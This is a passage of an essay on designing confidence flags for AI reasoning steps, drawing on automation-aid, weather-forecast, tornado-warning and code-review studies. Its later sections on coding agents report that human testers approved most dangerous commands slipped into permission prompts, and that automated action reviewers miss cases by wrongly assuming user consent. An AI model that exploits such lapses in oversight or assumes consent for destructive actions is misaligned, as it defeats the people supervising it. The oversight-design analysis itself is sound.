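People can also give too much weight to an aid that is worse than they are. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products by the length of bars, with an aid designed to be either better or worse than a typical participant. The students relied too little on the better aid, yet they still used the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they were right increased their use of the better aid and improved their results, but it didn't stop them from using the worse one. Readers of AI reasoning often get no such feedback, so they may be even less able to judge how much weight a confidence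 score deserves.

Research on graded cues has had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley list six earlier papers that found better performance with graded cues than with simple ones, and two that didn't. Those two are *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* and the chemical plant experiment with three and four stages, although participants in the latter made fewer wrong decisions.

One likely reason the results differ is that only the dot experiment gave participants evidence of their own. Participants in the chemical plant experiment saw only the alert, so a more informative alert improved their decisions. Those in the dot experiment had to combine the aid's confidence with what they saw, and they did this badly. Readers who can follow a reasoning step are more like the dot participants, while readers who can't judge the step at all are more like the chemical plant participants. The second group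 might therefore benefit more from a graded flag, if its levels are accurate.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the work that found a benefit from likelihood alarms, participants had a second task, which left them less time to check the advice themselves. Confidence information may be more useful when people are busy.

### Confidence labels on three-quarters-reliable advice

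Tatasciore and colleagues asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Participants also had to consider how much each factor mattered for the mission and how conditions such as rain affected it. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other. The aid was right on 75% of missions, and participants learned after each mission whether they and the aid had been right.

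For 67 of the participants, the aid also said that it was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Each block of 100 missions had the following mix:

| Label | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 |

The label "somewhat confident" appeared on 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations, so as a flag for errors it had 80% recall. Its precision was 40%. That is better than many of the scores for reasoning steps described earlier, but the labels didn't improve participants' accuracy.

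| Participants and label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% |
| With labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" only | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" only | 87% | 74% |

The labels changed how readily participants agreed with the aid, but not how well they could tell whether it was right. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice than when it was highly confident, but they also rejected more right advice. Their d-prime was about the same for both labels, at 1.9 and 1.8, while their criterion changed substantially.

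Participants took longer over the less confident advice, averaging 12.0 seconds for a correct decision, compared with 10.3 for the more confident advice. They may have looked at it more carefully, but the extra time didn't make them significantly better at judging it.

The comparison with the group that had no labels suggests that reassurance did more than warning. People rejected 74% of the wrong advice that carried the less confident label, hardly more than the 73% rejected without labels. But they rejected only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". In the catch-rate formula, r is 80%, a is 74%, b is 64% and d is 73%. The total is therefore

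0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 64% = 72%

So the labels' high recall wasn't enough to produce a benefit. The researchers didn't test these differences from the group without labels, and each participant saw only ten wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident", so the size of the drop is uncertain. But they assigned the labels to missions at random, so greater confidence about the subtlest errors doesn't explain the drop.

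Even someone who used these labels perfectly would have gained little. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an ideal decision-maker with a d-prime of 1.85 would be right on about 86% of missions without the labels and 88% with them. Knowing whether the advice is 60% or 90% likely to be right adds little when people can already judge it fairly well.

Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the shifts towards and away from agreement roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the overall effect might differ if "somewhat confident" were rare. A page of reasoning with a few flags would be more like that case, because most steps would carry the reassuring signal.

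### Showing the reasoning instead

The experiment also varied how much of the aid's reasoning people saw. Every participant did 100 missions with a basic display, which showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. In the other 100, the display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and a graph of how it had calculated the scores.

The aid sometimes left out a relevant condition, such as rain on a vehicle's route, and sometimes miscalculated a condition's effect. With the fuller display, participants could spot an omission because the condition's symbol was missing from the graph, and a miscalculation because the number next to the symbol was wrong. Some correct recommendations contained a harmless mistake, so participants couldn't succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they found an error.

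| | Basic display | Fuller reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d-prime | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

People were significantly better at judging the advice, and faster, when they saw the fuller reasoning. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the aid. The confidence labels didn't significantly change the fuller reasoning's effect on sensitivity, so there was no sign that a low-confidence label led people to make better use of the reasoning.

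However, almost all of the gain came from people accepting more correct advice. The share of wrong advice they rejected barely changed. Seeing the reasoning made them better at judging the advice but also readier to agree with it, and for wrong advice the two effects roughly cancelled out. If they had not become readier to agree, they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite similar results from their earlier work. They also describe an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanations made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In the job-screening experiment described earlier, too, people agreed more with an AI when they could see its reasoning.

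In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which the paper summarises, the researchers told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Fuller reasoning from the aid helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Those who expected the aid to be right may not have examined its reasoning closely enough to find its mistakes.

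## Do people act better on forecast probabilities than on plain warnings?

In experiments, people who saw the chance of bad weather generally made better decisions than people who saw only a single forecast or an instruction. But they often didn't know how high the chance had to be to justify acting. The evidence from tornado studies is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

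### When a probability is worth more than a warning

Suppose a road manager must decide each winter evening whether to salt the roads. Salting costs $1,000. If she doesn't salt and the temperature drops to freezing, she pays a $6,000 penalty. Tonight's forecast low is 35°F, with a 20% chance of freezing. Not salting would cost 20% × $6,000 = $1,200 on average, so she should salt. The same is true whenever the chance of freezing is above $1,000 / $6,000, or about 17%.

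She would make the same decision every night with a plain warning as with the exact number, if the forecaster knows these costs and issues the warning whenever the chance reaches 17%.

Suppose a manager in a quieter town faces a penalty of only $3,000, so his break-even point is 33%. If he followed the same warning on a night with a 20% chance of freezing, he would spend $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $600. With the probability, both managers can decide correctly. A probability is most useful when the people receiving a warning have different amounts to lose. It also helps when there are more than two options, such as keeping a crew on standby, because an 18% chance and a 90% chance produce the same warning.

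### The road-salting experiments

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested people on the first manager's problem. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 304 students made decisions for 120 simulated nights and could earn a few dollars by doing well. They learned the actual temperature after each decision. Everyone saw a forecast low, and three of the four groups saw something more:

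- One group saw the percentage chance of freezing.
- Another saw the same chance as a number of days out of 100.
- A third saw advice to salt or not to salt, based on the correct 17% threshold.

The forecasts were fairly accurate for half of the nights, with an average error of 3.3°F. For the other half, the researchers doubled the errors but kept the forecast temperatures the same. The larger errors raised the average chance of freezing from 25% to 36%.

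The table shows how much more people's decisions cost per night than the best possible decisions. It uses expected costs, calculated from the chance of freezing, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. It covers the 150 people who saw the accurate forecasts first.

| Forecast | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, large errors | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
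| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| With days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Both groups with probabilities did significantly better than the group with temperatures only. The advice didn't help significantly, even though anyone who followed it every night would have made the best possible decisions. On average, people stopped following it after only three nights. During the accurate period, the advice was to salt on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained either the arithmetic behind the advice or its long-run benefit. Neither explanation increased people's trust or lowered the average cost of their decisions.

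People who saw probabilities also coped better with large forecast errors. On nights when salting was the right choice in both periods, they salted 64% of the time when forecasts were accurate and 72% when errors were large. Everyone else went from salting 63% of the time to 58%. People who saw only a temperature got the same forecasts as before, along with more forecasts that turned out badly wrong, while people who saw probabilities could tell that freezing had become more likely.

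LeClerc suggests that probabilities protect forecasters from distrust when their forecasts are wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on decisions. People given probabilities trusted the forecasts more overall, but trust fell in every group when the errors grew, and the size of the fall didn't differ significantly between groups. Among the 134 people who saw the large errors first, the type of forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts became accurate. Seeing large errors early may have cancelled the benefit of the probabilities.

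Probabilities even seemed to make decisions worse on nights when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting. When it was between 17% and 23%, people who saw percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw only temperatures. Those who said they used a percentage cut-off gave an average of 31%, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 people who saw probabilities said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty.

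In a third experiment, people given both the probability and the advice made better decisions than people given only temperatures. But they still failed to salt on 51% to 60% of the nights just above the threshold, about the same as the 55% for people given only temperatures. No group got probabilities alone, so we can't tell whether the advice added anything.

### False alarms in the laboratory

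*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used the salting task to test whether people ignore advice after too many false alarms. The study varied how likely freezing had to be before people were advised to salt. Lowering this threshold produced more false alarms but missed fewer freezing nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so the correct threshold was 20%. The table gives the results for 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, as reported in LeClerc's dissertation.

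| Threshold for advice to salt | Share of advice to salt that was a false alarm | Freezing nights missed | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

People given neither advice nor a probability also averaged $1,084, so the advice with the most false alarms didn't help by itself. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% didn't significantly improve decisions, trust or how closely people followed the advice. Adding a probability to the 20% advice significantly improved decisions and led people to follow the advice more closely.

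The experiment covered only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show that false alarms are unimportant. Even the most selective advice was wrong more than half the time. Cutting false alarms to 10% or 20% might have had a much larger effect, but with these forecasts the advice would also have missed nearly every freezing night.

People trusted the advice with the 40% threshold slightly more than the advice with the correct threshold, even though the 40% threshold missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

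### False alarms and tornadoes

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so many people could die if false alarms make the public much more likely to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found evidence of this effect in tornado records from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

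However, casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues phoned 804 residents of areas affected by 17 recent weather events, usually tornadoes, within about a month of each one and asked how they had responded. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the casualty study. But a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict how common people there thought false alarms were.

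That makes the result hard to explain, since people can hardly lose trust in warnings because of false alarms they haven't noticed. Nobody officially tells the public that a warning was false, and people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. About 41% of respondents described it as an event that didn't happen as predicted, while 35% thought it meant a warning issued without good reason. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect how people respond.

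A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The average false-alarm rate in their counties was about 87%, but people guessed 39%. The actual rate didn't predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and respond more often.

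Neither survey is conclusive. Only 11% of the households in the phone survey's sample took part. The larger survey relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, and about 30% of its participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, so false-alarm rates varied less and any effect was harder to detect. The evidence doesn't show that people reliably stop responding to warnings that are often wrong, though fewer false alarms might still save lives.

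False tornado warnings may also be easier to forgive than wrongly flagged reasoning steps. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. A reader who checks a flagged step and finds no error has mostly lost time.

### What reviews of forecast research recommend

The salting results fit a much larger body of research. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) concludes that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, reports that this work identified 327 relevant studies. In nearly all of those that compared probabilities with definite forecasts, probabilities improved people's decisions, trust or understanding. These are separate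 outcomes, though, since people can understand a risk better without making better decisions about it.

Probabilities may help with tornadoes too. Current US warnings outline an area without showing how likely a tornado is in different parts of it. In two experiments, *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* compared that outline with five formats that included probabilities. When warnings included probabilities, people trusted them more and better understood how likely a tornado was.

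Words alone are risky, because people interpret them differently depending on the event. Mylne notes that someone who takes a "slight chance" of a shower to mean 1% to 5% may take the same phrase to mean 10% to 15% for a hurricane. A label such as "low confidence" could cause the same problem, so the review recommends putting a number beside the words. The evidence doesn't clearly favour percentages over frequencies such as "3 in 10", which is consistent with the small difference between them in the salting task.

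Forecasters also need to explain what the number refers to. People generally understand "30%" but may not know whether a 30% chance of rain applies to a place, a period or a whole region. The chatbot users described earlier had a similar problem with confidence scores.

### Cones and dots

The hurricane "cone of uncertainty" shows how a picture of uncertainty can mislead. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on a map to show where the centre of a storm will probably go over the next few days. The cone gets wider because forecasts get less accurate further ahead, but many people think it means that the storm will grow. The Center has traditionally drawn the cone so that the storm's centre stays inside it only about two-thirds of the time, and wind, rain and flooding can reach well beyond the centre, but some people treat the cone's edge as a boundary between danger and safety.

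The second mistake resembles a reader's belief that unflagged steps are safe. In both cases, a designer has drawn a sharp boundary where risk changes gradually, and people assume there is little risk outside it.

One alternative is to draw many possible storm tracks. According to Mylne, such displays make people more aware of unlikely outcomes but may distract them from the most likely ones.

Quantile dotplots use a similar idea for a single quantity, such as a bus's arrival time. Each dot represents an equally likely outcome. If a plot has 50 dots and 10 of them fall before 8:05, the bus has a 20% chance of arriving before then. The reader can find the chance by counting dots instead of judging the area under a curve.

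*When (ish) Is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) found that people estimated such chances somewhat more consistently from dotplots than from smooth curves. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions by paying people according to how well they timed their trip to the bus stop. With 50-dot plots, people's choices were worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than when they saw only a single predicted time.

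*Uncertain About Uncertainty*, a later experiment on weather decisions, describes dotplots as consistently more effective than many other displays. It also tested statements about how confident the forecaster was. People acted more cautiously when the forecaster was less sure, and took more risk than they should have when they weren't told how sure the forecaster was. Some people ignored all the information and made the same choice every time.

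Dotplots are less useful for reasoning steps than for bus arrivals. A bus can arrive at many different times, and the plot lets each passenger choose how much risk of missing the bus to accept. A step is either right or wrong, so a dotplot could show only a single percentage.

### Acting on a chance and checking a claim

A road manager can't find out tonight whether the roads will freeze, so she can only choose between a certain cost and a possible loss. But a reader can often find out whether a doubtful reasoning step is correct by checking it, because the step is already right or wrong.

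The arithmetic is similar if checking a step always reveals any error in it. If a check takes one minute, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time lost by missing it, is more than one minute. In the earlier example of 2,000 steps, 12.5% of the flagged steps and 0.7% of the unflagged ones were wrong.

| Cost of missing an error | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
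| Less than 8 minutes | Check nothing | Check nothing |
| 8 to 50 minutes | Check nothing | Check flagged steps |
| 50 to 148 minutes | Check everything | Check flagged steps |
| More than 148 minutes | Check everything | Check everything |

These flags should change which steps a reader checks only when a missed error would waste between about eight minutes and two and a half hours. Within that range, they prompt some worthwhile checking if the loss is under 50 minutes, and save time on steps that are probably right if it is longer. If a mistake could be much more serious, the reader should check every step, and the flags can only suggest where to start.

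If each step had a probability of error beside it, readers with more at stake could choose a lower cut-off for checking, as the two road managers could for salting. But this works only if the probabilities are accurate. Those in the salting task were reliable because the researchers generated the temperatures from them, but even one of the more successful scores for reasoning steps was poorly calibrated. A reader who applied a sensible cut-off to that score could still check the wrong steps.

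Forecast users also get much better feedback than people checking flagged AI reasoning. The students learned the temperature after every decision, whether or not they had salted. A reader who checks a flagged step may discover that the flag was false, but may never learn that an unflagged step they accepted was wrong. Readers could therefore see many false alarms and almost no missed errors. They might then trust the flags less while still trusting the unflagged steps too much.

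## How should flags on reasoning steps be designed?

A good interface would show few flags, and only on steps where the reader can settle a doubt that the system can't. Each flag would point to something specific to check, and the page would explain that a missing flag is only weak evidence that a step is correct. Nobody has tested this whole design on worked solutions. Experiments with AI answers directly support some parts of it, while others rest on analogies with older alerts or on argument alone.

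### When to flag a step

The case for a threshold is an argument about costs. A flag takes up some of the reader's time, and it pays off only if the step is wrong and the reader catches the error because of the flag. Let p be the chance that the step is wrong, g the gain in the catch rate from flagging it, L the cost of a missed error and c the cost of a check. On average a flag saves p × g × L, so the system should show one if

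p × g × L > c, which is the same as p > c / (g × L)

Suppose checking a flagged step takes one minute, a missed error wastes an hour, and a flag raises the reader's chance of catching an error by 40 percentage points. A flag is then worth showing if the step's chance of being wrong is above 1 / (0.4 × 60), or about 4%. For steps near that threshold, about 24 out of 25 flags would be false alarms.

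The term g, which is easy to forget, is close to zero for errors that readers would catch without a flag and for errors they would miss even with one. A gain of 40 points may also be optimistic. In the dictation experiment, underlining raised the catch rate on marked errors by 11 points, and a gain of that size would put the threshold at 15%.

The loss from missing an error (L) varies from step to step. Ranking steps by p × L, instead of by the probability of error (p) alone, would put a doubtful step that decides the answer above a more doubtful aside. This would serve part of the purpose of severity tiers in drug alerts.

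OpenAI uses a similar rule for an AI system that comments on programmers' code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, start with the chance that a comment is right times the cost it saves. They subtract the cost of checking the comment, and also the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. That last term matters for step flags because a reader may "correct" a step that was right. If a false flag does F minutes of damage on average, beyond the time spent checking, the threshold becomes

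p > (c + F) / (g × L + F)

With F at one minute, it rises from about 4% to 8%.

All of this requires an estimate of p, and most of the scores described earlier are too poorly calibrated for a cut-off of 4% or 8% to mean much. A designer could instead estimate p by having people check a sample of steps from each range of scores. If 6% of the sampled steps scored between 0.7 and 0.8 turn out to be wrong, then p is about 6% for that range, regardless of what the score was meant to measure.

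### Why each extra flag weakens the others

The rule treats g as fixed, but g probably falls as flags multiply. In the earlier example, 28 of the 224 flags are on wrong steps. With the figures above, the flags save 28 × 0.4 × 60 = 672 minutes and take 224 minutes to check, a net saving of 448 minutes. Adding 100 flags on steps that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, which is above the 4% threshold, would increase the net saving by 20 minutes if g stayed at 40%. But if the extra false alarms made readers slightly less attentive to every flag, so that g fell to 39%, that gain would disappear. If g fell to 35%, the net saving would be 79 minutes lower than without the extra flags.

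How quickly attention falls with step flags is unknown, so the evidence has to come from an analogy. AI coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, often stop to ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that company's agent approve 97% of these prompts. (An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.)

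A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless, and neither does a high override rate for drug alerts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate AI agent reviewing similar requests in OpenAI's coding tool approves about 99% of them. Most requests are harmless, so someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

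Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with each prompt making the next less effective, but it may overstate the effect. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, 17% is a very low catch rate for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

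People also get rid of prompts that annoy them. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Similarly, a reader annoyed by step flags might hide them all, which would reduce g to zero for the good flags as well as the bad ones.

This is why Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall in their code reviewer. They also keep it separate from the checks they use to train models, which can be oversensitive because no person has to read the results. Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, whereas doctors at the Alabama hospital accepted about 1% of allergy alerts. Selectivity is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two settings also differ in many other ways. Users can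 also tell the reviewer to report only the most serious problems or as many as possible. Step flags could offer the same choice, since a student and an engineer checking the same calculation have different values of L.

A second check can remove many false flags while lowering recall modestly. Anthropic's automatic check has a fast first stage that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one blocks, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If a flagging system had the same rates on the 2,000 steps, the first stage alone would flag 37 of the 40 errors and 167 correct steps. Both stages together would flag 33 errors and only 8 correct steps. The verifiers described earlier perform far worse than this on hard maths, and the 17% figure is based on just 52 real cases, but a second check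 still seems worthwhile for any system whose readers are losing patience.

### What a flag should tell the reader

There is direct evidence on how to design flags, but it comes from whole answers and short messages, not worked solutions. The table shows four possible flags for the wrong step, cos 208° = cos(−28°), in the cosine problem.

| Kind of flag | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Bare mark | ⚠ |
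| Hedge | I'm not sure this symmetry is right. |
| Reason | Symmetry about 180° pairs θ with 360° − θ, not with 180° − θ. |
| Checkable evidence | A calculator gives cos 208° = −0.883 but cos(−28°) = 0.883. |

A flag should cover as little text as possible. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Marie Curie in which only the year of her Nobel Prize is doubtful.

Hedges change how likely people think an AI's answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answers were right. With the AI's ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones: their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's internal confidence. In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure",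 "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people gave higher estimates when the opening expressed more confidence.

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two happened to agree. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to answer, matched wording didn't make their own answers more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions had been right 39% of the time. Knowing when to doubt an answer doesn't help readers much if they can't work out whether it's right.

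How well hedges work also depends heavily on where the system puts them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose a piece, placed it and reported back. Participants decided whether to accept each move or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to explain. Only 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five displays.

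| Display | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 0.0 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% | 0.3 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 0.9 |

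The hedges in the third row were oracle flags, which the researchers placed on about half of the wrong moves. People given these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. They accepted the hedged moves 25 points less often than people did with the description alone. If g were 25 points for reasoning steps, the threshold in the earlier example would be about 7%.

The hedges in the fourth row used the same words but followed the model's own uncertainty. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. When these hedges marked correct moves, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. People seem to have judged moves less accurately with them than with the description alone, although that difference wasn't significant. People clearly respond to the hedge wording, so a designer whose uncertainty score is weak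 should probably leave it out.

The plain description did better. It lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making people reject more right ones. It didn't mention any uncertainty, but it let people compare the AI's choice with what they had asked for.

A flag that gives a reason is more informative than one that only expresses doubt, but the reason can be wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write comments on specific passages of AI-written code. Some of the tests used subtle bugs that paid programmers had planted. CriticGPT caught many more of these than other programmers did, although those programmers typically had five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people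 did. Critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch the real bug and to include a false one.

The researchers also gave programmers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Programmers often deleted comments and less often added new ones. They seem to have been more useful for filtering the model's objections than for finding bugs it had missed, which fits the worry about unmarked errors. CriticGPT is now old, and Trębacz and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use, but with their newer reviewer there is still a tradeoff between catching real bugs and avoiding false alarms.

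A flag with an invented reason may do more harm than a false flag with no reason, because people find explanations persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and AI answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
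|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Sources | 68% | 73% |
| Both | 77% | 80% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though more careful people may click more. Since most participants never clicked, it would make sense to quote the relevant line from the source inside the flag.

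Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradiction like this and 83% of those with a consistent explanation. The result comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. This appears to be the experiment that Law and colleagues cite, but its interface didn't highlight the contradictions, so participants had to notice them unaided. Kim and colleagues propose that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This looks like one of the better uses for a step flag, because the reader can confirm the problem without looking anything up.

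*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of reasons with evidence. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with ten different forms of help from an AI fact-checker. They relied too much on help that included the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence. With only search results and quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

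That fits the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, where fuller reasoning helped but confidence labels didn't. A flag should therefore lead with evidence if the system has any, and otherwise with a short reason. But the advantage may not last. As Jain's participants became more practised, even the plain evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them perform worse.

### What to ask of the reader

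One option is to make readers judge the reasoning before they see any flags. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to commit to a decision first. Hiding the marks on mammograms until people had finished a first search also helped on balance. Both results come from other tasks, so they may not apply to reasoning steps. The drawback is that readers have to check every line first, which flags are supposed to spare them. The method makes sense when a missed error would be serious enough to justify a full read anyway.

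Another option is to prompt the reader at every line, without hinting at which lines are doubtful. KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes an interface that does this for AI search answers. Its prompts suggest things to check, based on common kinds of AI error. In an experiment with 16 people, the interface helped them filter out distorted claims, but they took longer and found the task more demanding than with one that gave an AI's verdicts.

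If every line carries the same prompt, no line looks safe by comparison, and a bad confidence score can't point the reader to the wrong place. But permission prompts are fairly uniform too, and the testers who faced them approved most of the dangerous commands. One experiment with sixteen people can't show whether readers would still answer a prompt on every line after a month. My guess is that such prompts would work better as training for new users than as a permanent feature.

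The easiest option is to attach a specific check to each flag. Readers have to work out how to follow a flag like "Check this step", but they can follow "Compare cos 208° with cos(−28°) on a calculator" in a few seconds. A specific check therefore lowers c, and it probably also raises g because readers are less likely to skim the line. This recommendation rests mostly on argument, since the U-Lens experiment can't separate the effect of its suggested checks from the effects of its other features.

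It may also be better to ask readers one question about the overall method than to flag many individual lines, because readers who would ignore the flags might think seriously about the question. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The comparison is loose, since users must have rejected some plans because they preferred a different one, not because they found a mistake.

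### When to leave the reader out

A flag is a way of handing a doubt to a person, which helps only if the person is more likely than the system to get it right. The same condition applies to routing, in which an AI handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. If people are better than the AI on the cases they receive, total accuracy rises by

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

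Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with the most common one. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised total accuracy to 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain of 1.6 points (14.6% of the sentences times a difference of 10.8 points). With the quotations and search results, total accuracy reached 91.3%.

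This is good direct evidence that people can help even an AI that is more accurate than they are. But these people could search the web, and several of them rated each sentence. The researchers also chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. A single reader who can't judge the flagged step is more like the participants in Steyvers's experiments, who did worse than the AI when they overruled it. That reader should be able to send the step to a better model, a calculator or an expert.

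In the cosine problem, for example, the step is wrong because cos 208° and cos(−28°) have opposite signs. Once the system has calculated the signs, it should correct the step instead of asking the reader to.

Coding agents already work this way. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 would have needed a person's permission. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so only three questions reached a person. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

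The mistakes these checks make help show what people should still decide. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" some work hadn't agreed to have its history overwritten. Further reasoning can't settle what the user meant, but the user can clarify it in seconds. In a worked solution, flags are likewise most useful on steps that depend on the reader's own situation or wishes.

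### How to avoid implying that the rest is correct

A system that resolves most of its doubts will show many pages without flags, and readers may assume that those pages are correct. Trębacz and colleagues call this a serious risk with their code reviewer. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model hadn't hedged, compared with 56% of the same moves when there were no hedges at all. With the oracle hedges, however, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%. The numbers of moves are small and the researchers didn't test either difference, so it isn't certain that missing flags falsely reassure people.

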